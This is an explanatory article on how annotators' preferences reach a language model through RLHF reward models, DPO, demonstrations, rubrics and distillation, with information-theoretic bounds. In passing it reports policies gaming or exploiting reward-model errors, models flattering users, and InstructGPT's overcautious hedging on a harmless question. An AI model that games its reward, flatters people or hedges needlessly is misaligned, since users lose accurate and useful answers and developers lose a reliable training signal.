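# What a reward model passes from individual annotators to the language model it trains

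## How do annotators' judgments reach a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Annotators (also called raters or labelers) read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks and gives any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

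RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) lists it between supervised training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The last step does not use the annotators' picks directly. Anything about the annotators that reaches the language model must come through the reward model's scores or another route, such as example answers that the same people wrote.

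### The three stages

The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with nearly the same methods it later used for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors using a screening test.

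In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The version produced by supervised fine-tuning is the reference policy. It stays fixed, and the policy's change during later training is measured against it.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers, most of which the supervised model had written. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a copy of the supervised model, removed its output layer and trained it to produce one number for any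 prompt and answer.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm changed the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

Many pipelines now use an AI judge for some comparisons, meaning a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. He describes human judgments as noisy with little systematic bias, and AI judgments as consistent but biased. A quirk that an AI judge repeats thousands of times is much more likely to affect the trained model than the taste of one person among forty, so a result about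 AI judges is weak evidence about people.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. It assumes that every answer has a strength, r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

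Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. The less expected choice also changes the gap between the scores more. A pick of A widens the gap with strength 0.27, while a pick of B narrows it with strength 0.73. If 73 annotators in 100 pick A, these effects cancel and the gap stays the same, so its size reflects how the annotators were divided.

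### From scores to a new policy

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) over answers the policy writes. If the policy has doubled an answer's probability, that answer contributes log 2, about 0.69. Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include this KL penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained only to maximize the score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

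The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference policy's probability) × e^(r / beta)

Annotators' judgments enter this expression only through r. The expression also shows how strongly training can amplify them. Suppose the two answers from before, with a score gap of 1, were equally likely under the reference policy. With beta at 1, the ideal policy favours A by 2.7 to 1, the same 73-to-27 split as among the annotators. With beta at 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1, so it almost never writes B. Actual training stops short of the ideal, but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards giving the majority's preferred answer nearly every time.

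GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an alternative to PPO for this stage, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one version of it. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Direct preference learning trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its best-known forms are DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, and IPO (identity preference optimisation), which does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

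### What reaches the policy and what does not

During reinforcement learning, the policy's training uses prompts, the policy's own answers, and the scores of those answers, plus a KL penalty that depends on the reference policy and not on any annotator's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts for this stage as coming "without any human labels". Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that if a prompt does come with a ready-made answer, the training discards that answer.

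The reinforcement learning stage does not use the answers that annotators compared, their choices, or any record of who made them. Direct preference learning, by contrast, trains the language model on those answers and choices. Pappu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to reproduce such text after IPO, a direct preference learning method, than after RLHF.

Much of the information about annotators is lost before the reward model is trained. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents a comparison in the usual form, as a prompt, two answers, and a label of 0 or 1. This form records neither who the annotator was nor how strongly they preferred one answer. Lambert notes that some early projects asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a choice between the two answers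 for training. Where several people judge the same pair, developers may also merge their judgments by majority vote before training any model, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts as part of the basic pipeline.

Removing annotators' names from the data does not remove their preferences, though. An annotator who always marks down answers with emojis may contribute hundreds of choices that favor answers without them, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to fit those choices regardless of who made them.

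### Five things that might get through

It helps to imagine one particular annotator. Say she is a retired nurse, one of a team of forty, and she dislikes answers that open with an expression of sympathy. At least five different things could pass from her work into the policy:

- The text of a training example. One of the answers she compared contained a phone number, and the right prompt makes the policy print it.
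- The fact that she took part. Someone who studies the policy can work out that her judgments were in the data, even without learning what she likes.
- Her own preferences. The policy opens with sympathy a little less often because she was on the team.
- The preferences of a group. Nurses, or people over sixty, judged differently from the rest, and the policy leans their way.
- A habit that many annotators share. Nearly everyone on the team picked the longer answer, and the policy became long-winded.

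Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for another. Researchers have documented shared habits well. Min and colleagues single out a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter or agree with the user, and Lambert adds a preference for certain formatting. A policy that writes long-winded answers may well have learned to do so from human judgments, but we can't infer anything about the nurse from that. Conversely, a policy could pick up her distaste for sympathy without being able to reproduce a single sentence she read.

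Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators might have, and whether any of this counts as a fault depends on the role. If annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the nurse's private taste is an error, and the designers may overrule it. If they supply evidence, her taste counts to the extent that it helps us learn the facts or what her community thinks. If they have authority as a representative sample of the public, her vote should carry some weight simply because it is hers, and a pipeline that erased it would be faulty.

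### Leaving one annotator out

A single test applies to most of these cases: would the policy differ if the developers had left out this annotator's judgments? In symbols, for an annotator a and some measurement M of the policy,

effect of a = average M with a's judgments in the data − average M without them

M can be any measurable property of the policy, such as how often it opens with sympathy or how likely it is to print a given phone number. The averages are over repeated training runs, because even two runs on identical data give slightly different policies.

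The idea comes from research on memorisation. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined the counterfactual memorisation of a document as how much better a model predicts the document when trained with it than when trained without it. Retraining once for every document would take far too much computation, so they trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they then compared the models trained on it with those that were not. The same method would work with random subsets of annotators, at least for small models.

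They found that models whose training data included a certain news item in capital letters predicted its next word-piece correctly about 65 percentage points more often than models whose data left it out. For a stock-market notice that existed in many near-identical copies, the difference was under 4 points, because models that had not trained on the notice itself could predict it from the other copies.

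The same goes for people. If ten of the nurse's colleagues also dislike sympathetic openings, removing her alone may change nothing measurable, even though the policy reflects her view well. The test measures only what she alone contributed, so a result near zero can mean either that her preference did not get through or that others supplied it too.

To test the effect of a group's preferences, the developers have to leave out the whole group's judgments. A habit that every annotator shares is harder to test, because leaving out everyone who has it would leave no judgments to train on. The experimenter has to change the judgments instead. Min and colleagues did something similar with a reward model's data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers, then tested whether they could trace the flipped labels.

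If the InstructGPT contractors had shared the ranking evenly, each would have covered about 800 prompts, or 2.5% of the data. Removing any 2.5% will move a policy slightly, so a fair test compares removing the nurse's judgments with removing an equally large random sample of everyone's. The comparison shows whether removing hers moves the policy further, or in a way that reflects her known tastes.

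Researchers can also run the test on the reward model alone, which takes much less computation. Min and colleagues avoid retraining by using influence functions, which estimate from a model's gradients how it would change if one comparison counted for slightly more or less. Ouyang and colleagues ran a rougher version of the test by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. Most of what the models had learned applied to both, though the 2.8-point difference seems to reflect something particular to the people in the training data.

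If the nurse's judgments don't change the reward model and nothing else from her reaches the policy, the policy cannot depend on her. Even if her judgments do change the reward model, the policy may stay the same, because the change may affect only the scores of answers that the policy never writes, or may be too small to outweigh the KL penalty and the noise of training.

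## Is the reward model really the only channel?

When a developer trains a separate reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, the annotators' comparisons can affect that training only through the reward model's scores. But developers also use people's work at other stages, and some of it reaches the policy without passing through a reward model. For example, the retired nurse could rank answers all week and still influence the policy most clearly through one example answer she wrote.

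InstructGPT already had several of these routes. One team of contractors wrote the example answers (demonstrations), ranked the model's outputs and then did the main evaluations of the finished models.

### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning works through a demonstration one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it makes the writer's next token more likely, given the prompt and everything written so far. The loss for a demonstration with tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on is

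−[log P(y1 | prompt) + log P(y2 | prompt, y1) + log P(y3 | prompt, y1, y2) + …]

A comparison records only which of two existing answers somebody preferred. When a person writes a demonstration, the model learns to copy their phrasing, facts, spelling and way of opening a reply. Going by the counts and average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, the InstructGPT demonstrations came to a little over half a million tokens. Split equally among 40 contractors, that would be about 14,000 tokens each, and the model was trained on the text twice before reinforcement learning began.

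Reinforcement learning doesn't wipe this out. The formula for the ideal policy implies that, for any two answers A and B,

new odds of A over B = reference policy's odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

If the demonstrations taught the model to open with sympathy one time in five, and the reward model gives both kinds of opening the same score, the exponent is zero and the ideal policy still opens with sympathy one time in five. It keeps any other habit of the demonstrators that doesn't affect the score in the same way. But even a small difference in score can outweigh the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues set beta at 0.02, and at that setting a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of using the higher-scoring opening by about 150.

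Memorised text, like habits, can survive reinforcement learning. In code-completion experiments, Pappu and colleagues found that most examples a model had memorised in fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

Some developers still use this route on purpose. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes adding answers by human experts to the reinforcement learning stage as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". Its developers had noticed that a model trained only on model-written text drifts towards a wordy, formulaic style, and they wanted some human style to reach the model.

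### Prompts

Annotators also write prompts. Before InstructGPT, customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI asked its contractors to write some. A contractor might make up any task, write an instruction with several worked examples, or turn a use case from OpenAI's waiting list into a prompt. The contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 20% of those for the reward model, and none of those for reinforcement learning.

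A prompt determines what the model practises, but not what counts as a good answer. If the nurse writes forty prompts about dressing wounds, the policy practises more questions about wounds, but the prompts don't pass on her dislike of sympathetic openings. They might pass on a little of her wording. The policy trains on each prompt repeatedly (about eight times for InstructGPT), and Pappu and colleagues found that a model can memorise data from the reinforcement learning stage, though they judged the risk low.

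Professional prompt writers may now have more influence through their prompts than InstructGPT's contractors did. The GLM-5 team developed maths and science questions with annotation companies and used them in reinforcement learning. The team favoured questions that its previous model rarely or never got right but that stronger models could solve. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so annotators could affect the policy through their choice of subject but almost not at all through their taste in prose.

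### Comparisons without a reward model

DPO does without a reward model by turning the formula for the ideal policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(answer) = beta × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives

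P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(beta × [log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − log(policy(B) / reference(B))])

Training then adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model. The answers the nurse compared become training text for the policy, which is why Pappu and colleagues were concerned about leakage.

DPO exposes the policy to the text an annotator read, but that doesn't mean her taste gets through more strongly, because DPO still fits one function to everybody's choices, with no record of who made which. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of collecting expert judgments, describes both DPO and RLHF as standard tools, so the distinction between the text she read and her taste matters in practice.

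### Choosing between models and recycling their answers

People also judge finished models, and developers use the results to decide what to release. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether better benchmark results mean a better experience for users. For InstructGPT, the contractors' preferences between models' answers were the main measure of success.

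Choosing among eight candidate models conveys at most three bits, as much as three yes-or-no answers, so the nurse cannot teach a model a phrase this way. But the choice affects the whole model at once. If two candidates are nearly tied and one writes more effusively, her vote could decide which one the public gets.

The evaluators may also have different instructions from the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. So the same person, with the same views, could favour one kind of answer through the reward model and another through the evaluation.

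Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose the final versions of models trained only with supervised learning, because the scores predicted human ratings better than validation loss did. The annotators' comparisons used to train the reward model therefore influenced models that had no reinforcement learning.

Another option is to use answers that scored well as new demonstrations. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI fine-tuned davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, on human-written demonstrations and highly scored samples from its models, and didn't use a reward model and PPO until the next version, davinci-003. When the scores come from people, as they did here, this method bypasses the reward model. The samples contain none of the annotator's own wording, since a model wrote them, but her scores help decide which ones are used, and fine-tuning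 trains the model to imitate everything in them. For example, if she gave an answer top marks for its clear advice despite its sympathetic opening, the model learns the opening too.

### Written rubrics

In the newest of these routes, people write a rubric of what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge applies it. *JudgmentBench* names rubrics and preferences as the two main kinds of feedback for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

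*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. Each criterion has a weight, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it shouldn't. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Say a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for the correct dose, and −2 for opening with sympathy. An answer that covers urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns 5/8, or 0.625. If it also opens with sympathy, it earns 3/8, or 0.375.

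If the nurse wrote that rubric, she has far more influence than she had as one of forty annotators. Nobody outvotes her, and the judge applies her rule to every answer it covers. A colleague can also read her rule and delete it, which isn't possible with a reward model trained on her comparisons because it contains no written rule.

Rubrics can also come from comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a language model learns to write rubrics for research reports. It proposes several for each question, and part of its reward depends on whether a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The rest depends on the rubric's format and an AI judge's assessment of its quality. A second model then learns to write reports that score highly on the rubrics. The annotators' judgments still pass through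 a scoring system, but they must first be put into words, so a preference that the rubric writer cannot express is unlikely to reach the second model.

In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to written principles. The designers choose the principles, but Coyne points out that what the model treats as "harmful" in a given case depends on its original training text. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, chosen for example to be representative, picks the principles. Members of the public can then influence a model without comparing any answers.

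### What developers do now

Recent technical reports describe mixtures of reward sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes reinforcement learning in which the source of reward depends on whether answers can be checked. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, while a language model checks answers in science and maths. For everything else, a generative reward model (a language model that does the judging) compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The developers trained this reward model on preference pairs, with a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss. An AI judge with a rubric grades research reports. The designers also give a score of zero to any answer with invented citations or overconfident claims, and this rule can override the preferences in the training data.

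The GLM-5 team combines fixed rules with two sorts of reward model, conventional and generative. The conventional ones give steadier scores but are easier for the policy to game. *GLM-5* does not credit human comparisons when it explains this mixture, and instead stresses the human contribution of experts' writing. If that description is accurate, people affect the model's style more through examples than through rankings, the reverse of what the standard picture of RLHF suggests.

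Google's report on an earlier generation of its models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), still lists reward modelling as a separate stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It emphasises checkable rewards and model-generated rewards, and Google also used the model itself to help with quality control.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds one more step between annotators and the released model. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning data and reward models. It then trained a single model to imitate them all, a process called distillation. GLM-5 ends with a similar step. The student writes an answer, and for each token training uses

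log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the log of the ratio is log 4, about 1.39, and training makes the student more likely to produce the token. The student therefore learns from another model's token-by-token probabilities, not from reward scores. It can learn whatever a specialist teacher picked up from its demonstrators or its reward model, but the probabilities don't show which of the two a behavior came from.

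Other companies disclose much less. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, reported that OpenAI had revealed little about how it built GPT-5.6 beyond broad categories of data, including data from users and from human trainers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, describes InstructGPT's annotators in some detail but found no further information about those for GPT-4 and later work. For most leading models, outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment entered through each route, even if a model is described as "trained with RLHF".

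### Whose judgment is supposed to get through?

The InstructGPT contractors came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and OpenAI screened them on four things:

- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive that the researchers did
- whether they ranked answers the way the researchers did
- how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7
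- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers set soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the first two and a score of about 6 on the third. They also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Almost three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and only one was over 55.

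Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and Coyne takes this as good evidence that the contractors' job was to extend the designers' judgment. But the researchers' preferences are only one of several influences that Ouyang and colleagues describe. They list the contractors' own preferences first and also include those of OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The screening is better evidence for Coyne's reading than the quoted statement is.

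One of the model's faults shows how the designers' preferences could reach it through the annotators. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this sort of hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility, and the reward model learned that preference. They didn't test the explanation. If it is right, the hedging came partly from the instructions given to the annotators rather than from the annotators' own traits.

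Screening also did not make the contractors interchangeable. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired without the screening test. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one contractor, so there was no second vote to correct an unusual choice before it entered the data.

Whether that is a problem depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. If they extend the designers' judgment, developers should choose people who judge as the designers would, check their answers against the designers' own, and treat disagreement as noise. Ideally, the annotators would be interchangeable. The screening for InstructGPT mostly follows this approach. Coyne notes that the fourth test fits it badly, since asking people which groups they understand assumes they know things the designers don't.

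If annotators are there to supply evidence, how developers should choose them and treat their disagreements depends on what the evidence is about. For a question of fact, such as a safe dose, developers should look for expertise, and agreement among annotators is a good sign. The language model should learn from the nurse's knowledge but not her taste in openings. For a question about what a community finds offensive, developers need annotators who represent the community, and they should preserve the split in opinion rather than reduce it to a single verdict. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in the evidence category because the company mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement.

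Under the authority model, the annotators act as a small legislature for the public, so removing people who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension inconsistent. Still, no single annotator has authority on her own. The nurse is entitled to have her vote counted along with everyone else's, but not to see her habits in the finished model. If the group decides by majority, she can be fairly outvoted and have no visible effect on the model.

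Coyne advises using separate pipelines for separate questions. On this view, designers should largely decide the model's tone, since it is their product and no fact settles the matter, so they may overrule the nurse about sympathetic openings. The public should decide whether a model takes a stance on a contested political question, and her vote on that should count as much as a designer's. A pipeline that puts both kinds of judgment into one reward model cannot treat them differently. Even if developers weighted her political judgments perfectly in the reward model, the demonstrations might already have taught the policy somebody else's answer.

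## How much information can pass through a reward model?

If a developer ensures that annotators' comparisons can reach the policy only through a reward model's scores, information theory sets an upper limit on how much information about the annotators the policy can contain. The proof is short, but the limit is so high that it rules out very little.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or of any yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If X can take several values with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, its entropy is

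H(X) = −[p1 × log2(p1) + p2 × log2(p2) + …]

If a judgment is equally likely to have come from any of forty annotators, the entropy of the annotator's identity is log2(40), or about 5.3 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Say Y is a clue that always narrows the forty annotators down to ten. The remaining uncertainty is log2(10), about 3.3 bits, so the clue carries 2 bits about who the annotator is. A clue unrelated to her identity carries 0 bits, the minimum, because mutual information is never negative.

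### Why the policy can't hold more than the reward model

The data processing inequality covers cases where X affects Z only by way of Y. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In other words, a photocopy can lose detail from a page but can't restore detail that the page never had. To prove it, split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two different ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

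The second term on the left is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The second term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

In RLHF the chain runs from annotators to comparisons to reward model to policy, which gives

I(annotators; policy) ≤ I(annotators; reward model) ≤ I(annotators; comparisons)

"Annotators" can stand for anything about them, such as who they were, what they like or whether the nurse was on the team, and the inequality holds in each case.

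This limit holds only if the prompts, the starting model and the random choices made in training would be the same whoever the annotators were. InstructGPT did not meet this condition, because the contractors who ranked answers also wrote the demonstrations that shaped the starting model. In such a case, the reward model, the prompts and the starting model together set the limit. If developers repeat the cycle with new comparisons, the limit depends on all the reward models they used.

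*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on why two-stage training works, starts from this same inequality. Passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and the policy's own samples can't create any, yet RLHF often does better than direct preference learning. The paper proposes that this happens because judging answers is simpler than writing them, so a model can learn to judge well from limited data more easily than it can learn to write well. A loss of information therefore need not make the policy worse, and it also need not remove any particular thing, such as an annotator's taste.

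### How many bits the comparisons carry

A choice between two answers has two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. It usually carries far less about the annotator. If everyone on the team would have picked answer A, we learn nothing specific about the nurse when she picks it.

The InstructGPT contractors ranked several answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons but carries at most log2(4!), or about 4.6 bits, because the comparisons can't contradict one another. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. Over 33,000 prompts, and ignoring ties, the rankings could therefore carry between about 150,000 and 610,000 bits, far more than the 5.3 bits needed to identify one of forty contractors.

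The reward model has enough capacity to store all the information in the rankings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored about 3.95 bits per parameter. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, it could store 12 billion bits, roughly 20,000 times the most that the rankings could carry. The reward model may well not use that capacity, but if it fails to store information about the nurse, lack of space won't be the reason.

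Weak tastes are harder to detect. Suppose we know that the nurse has some leaning about sympathetic openings, but not which way it goes. If she likes them she picks the sympathetic answer 60% of the time instead of 50%, and if she dislikes them she picks it 40% of the time. With both directions equally likely at the start, the information in one choice is

1 − H(60–40 choice) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits

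At that rate she supplies one bit in about 34 comparisons. Several comparisons together supply somewhat less than the sum of their separate contributions, because later choices partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. Someone who guesses her taste from the majority of her choices will be right about 88% of the time after 34 comparisons and about 97% after 80. An InstructGPT contractor's share of about 800 prompts would provide those 80 comparisons if one prompt in ten set a sympathetic opening against a plain one.

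This calculation assumes that somebody looks at her choices separately. A reward model is fitted to her choices and everyone else's together, and pooling the data can cancel out a preference that would be easy to see in hers alone.

### How many bits the scores carry

The next stage passes on scores. GRPO turns them into advantages, the numbers that set how strongly training pushes each answer up or down. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula:

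advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

GRPO discards both the overall level of the scores for a prompt and how widely they spread. Three answers with scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do answers with scores of 100.5, 101 and 101.5, or 5, 10 and 15. Training then applies each answer's single advantage to every token in it, a standard practice that *ARCA* (2026) aims to change.

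A lot of information can still get through. A group of eight answers with different scores can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 orders, so the ranking carries at most log2(40,320), or about 15.3 bits, and the exact sizes of the advantages can carry more. Training uses thousands of groups, and the rankings of 10,000 groups could carry up to 153,000 bits, almost 29,000 times the number needed to identify one annotator out of forty.

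Most of those bits will concern which answers are clear, correct or complete, and many will be redundant. The figure doesn't show that the policy learns about individual annotators, only that the channel's limited capacity doesn't rule it out.

### Reading the rewards back out of the policy

In the ideal case, the policy keeps nearly everything the reward model contains, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the reward model works as a filter.

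Take one prompt, and write p(y) for the policy's probability of answer y, q(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the score. The formula for the ideal policy, p*, with its constant written out as Z, is

p*(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) × e^(r(y) / beta) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

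r(y) = beta × log[p*(y) / q(y)] + beta × log Z

Put this expression for r(y) into the quantity that training maximises, the average score minus beta × KL(p ‖ q). The reference policy's terms cancel, which leaves

beta × log Z − beta × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second part is a penalty that is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the best possible policy.

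DPO relies on log Z cancelling between two answers to the same prompt. This also lets us calculate the difference between the answers' scores from the two models' probabilities.

For example, suppose the reference policy opens with sympathy 20% of the time, the reward model scores sympathetic openings 0.1 lower than plain ones, and beta is 0.1. The ideal policy then opens with sympathy about 8.4% of the time. Anyone with both policies can compute log(0.084 / 0.2), about −0.865, and log(0.916 / 0.8), about 0.135. The difference is −1, and multiplying it by beta gives the original reward gap of −0.1.

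*An RL View of OPD* (2026), a paper on distillation, defines the reward with the same expression, the log of the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, show that this log-ratio is the only optimal reward for learning a target policy if people's preferences encode exactly what would turn the reference policy into that target.

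The ideal policy loses only beta × log Z, a constant for each prompt. The comparisons never determined that constant, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. So if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the ideal policy holds exactly as much information about the annotators as the reward model's score differences do. If the nurse lowered the score of sympathetic openings by a hundredth of a point, that change can still be recovered from the ideal policy.

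### Where information gets lost in practice

Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways, and any of them could remove an annotator's influence.

The reward model may not fit the annotators' judgments. RLHF theory usually assumes realisability, meaning that some true reward explains people's preferences and the model can represent it. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO both match the best policy when nothing is misspecified, but may not if the reward model or the policy is too limited, or if there are too few comparisons. Realisability is doubtful with forty annotators, because if the nurse dislikes sympathetic openings and a colleague loves them, no single score for an answer that opens this way can be right for both.

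The policy also gets scores only for answers it writes. InstructGPT used 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts about eight times each, which produced roughly 250,000 scored answers. Even if the reward model has perfectly learned the nurse's firm view about answers written in verse, her view doesn't affect the policy unless the policy tries writing verse.

Some developers drop the KL penalty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it as optional in this kind of training, and *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* sets beta to zero. Without the penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so it shows which answer scored highest, but not by how much or how the others ranked. A moderate penalty therefore preserves more of the reward model's detail than no penalty does, even though it moves the policy less.

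Finally, recovering the rewards requires beta and exact probabilities from both models. Someone who can only chat with the policy has to estimate the probabilities from samples. A fall in sympathetic openings from 20% to 8.4% would show up within a few hundred replies, but a preference between two answers that the policy almost never writes would take far too many samples to find.

### The limit on human feedback itself

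The calculations so far start from the comparisons. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts earlier, with the person who makes them. Cao draws on the idea of bounded rationality, that people judge with limited time and attention, and models a human judgment as a channel with two stages:

U → H → Y

U is what the person truly wants in a given context, H is the judgment they form, and Y is the feedback they give. The steps from U to H and from H to Y each have a capacity, the most information they can pass on. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more information about U than the smaller of the two capacities. C is that limit, averaged over contexts.

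Cao then imagines M different things the person might want, all equally likely, each with an action that suits it and fails for the others. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking missing information to unavoidable mistakes, gives a floor on the average loss. In the simplest case, where a right action costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, the floor is

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log2(M)

with C in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible wants, so that log2(M) is 10. If the feedback carries at most 4 bits, any learner errs at least half the time. A single comparison carries at most 1 bit, which puts the floor at 80%.

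The formula does not include the number of labels, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below the floor if capacity and the complexity of values stay fixed. On this account, once training has extracted the useful signal, further optimisation fits the regularities of the channel, which might help explain why models flatter users or exploit flaws in the reward.

The conclusion depends heavily on Cao's setup, in which each piece of feedback concerns a freshly drawn want and the learner must act on that one piece. A thousand labels about a thousand different wants leave each want as uncertain as before. But an annotator's tastes persist from one comparison to the next. If a person keeps the same want throughout, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick it out of 1,024 possible wants. Information from repeated noisy answers also accumulates, as it does for the nurse and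 her sympathetic openings. Cao's upper bound on how much information the trained model can hold about people's wants also grows in proportion to the number of samples.

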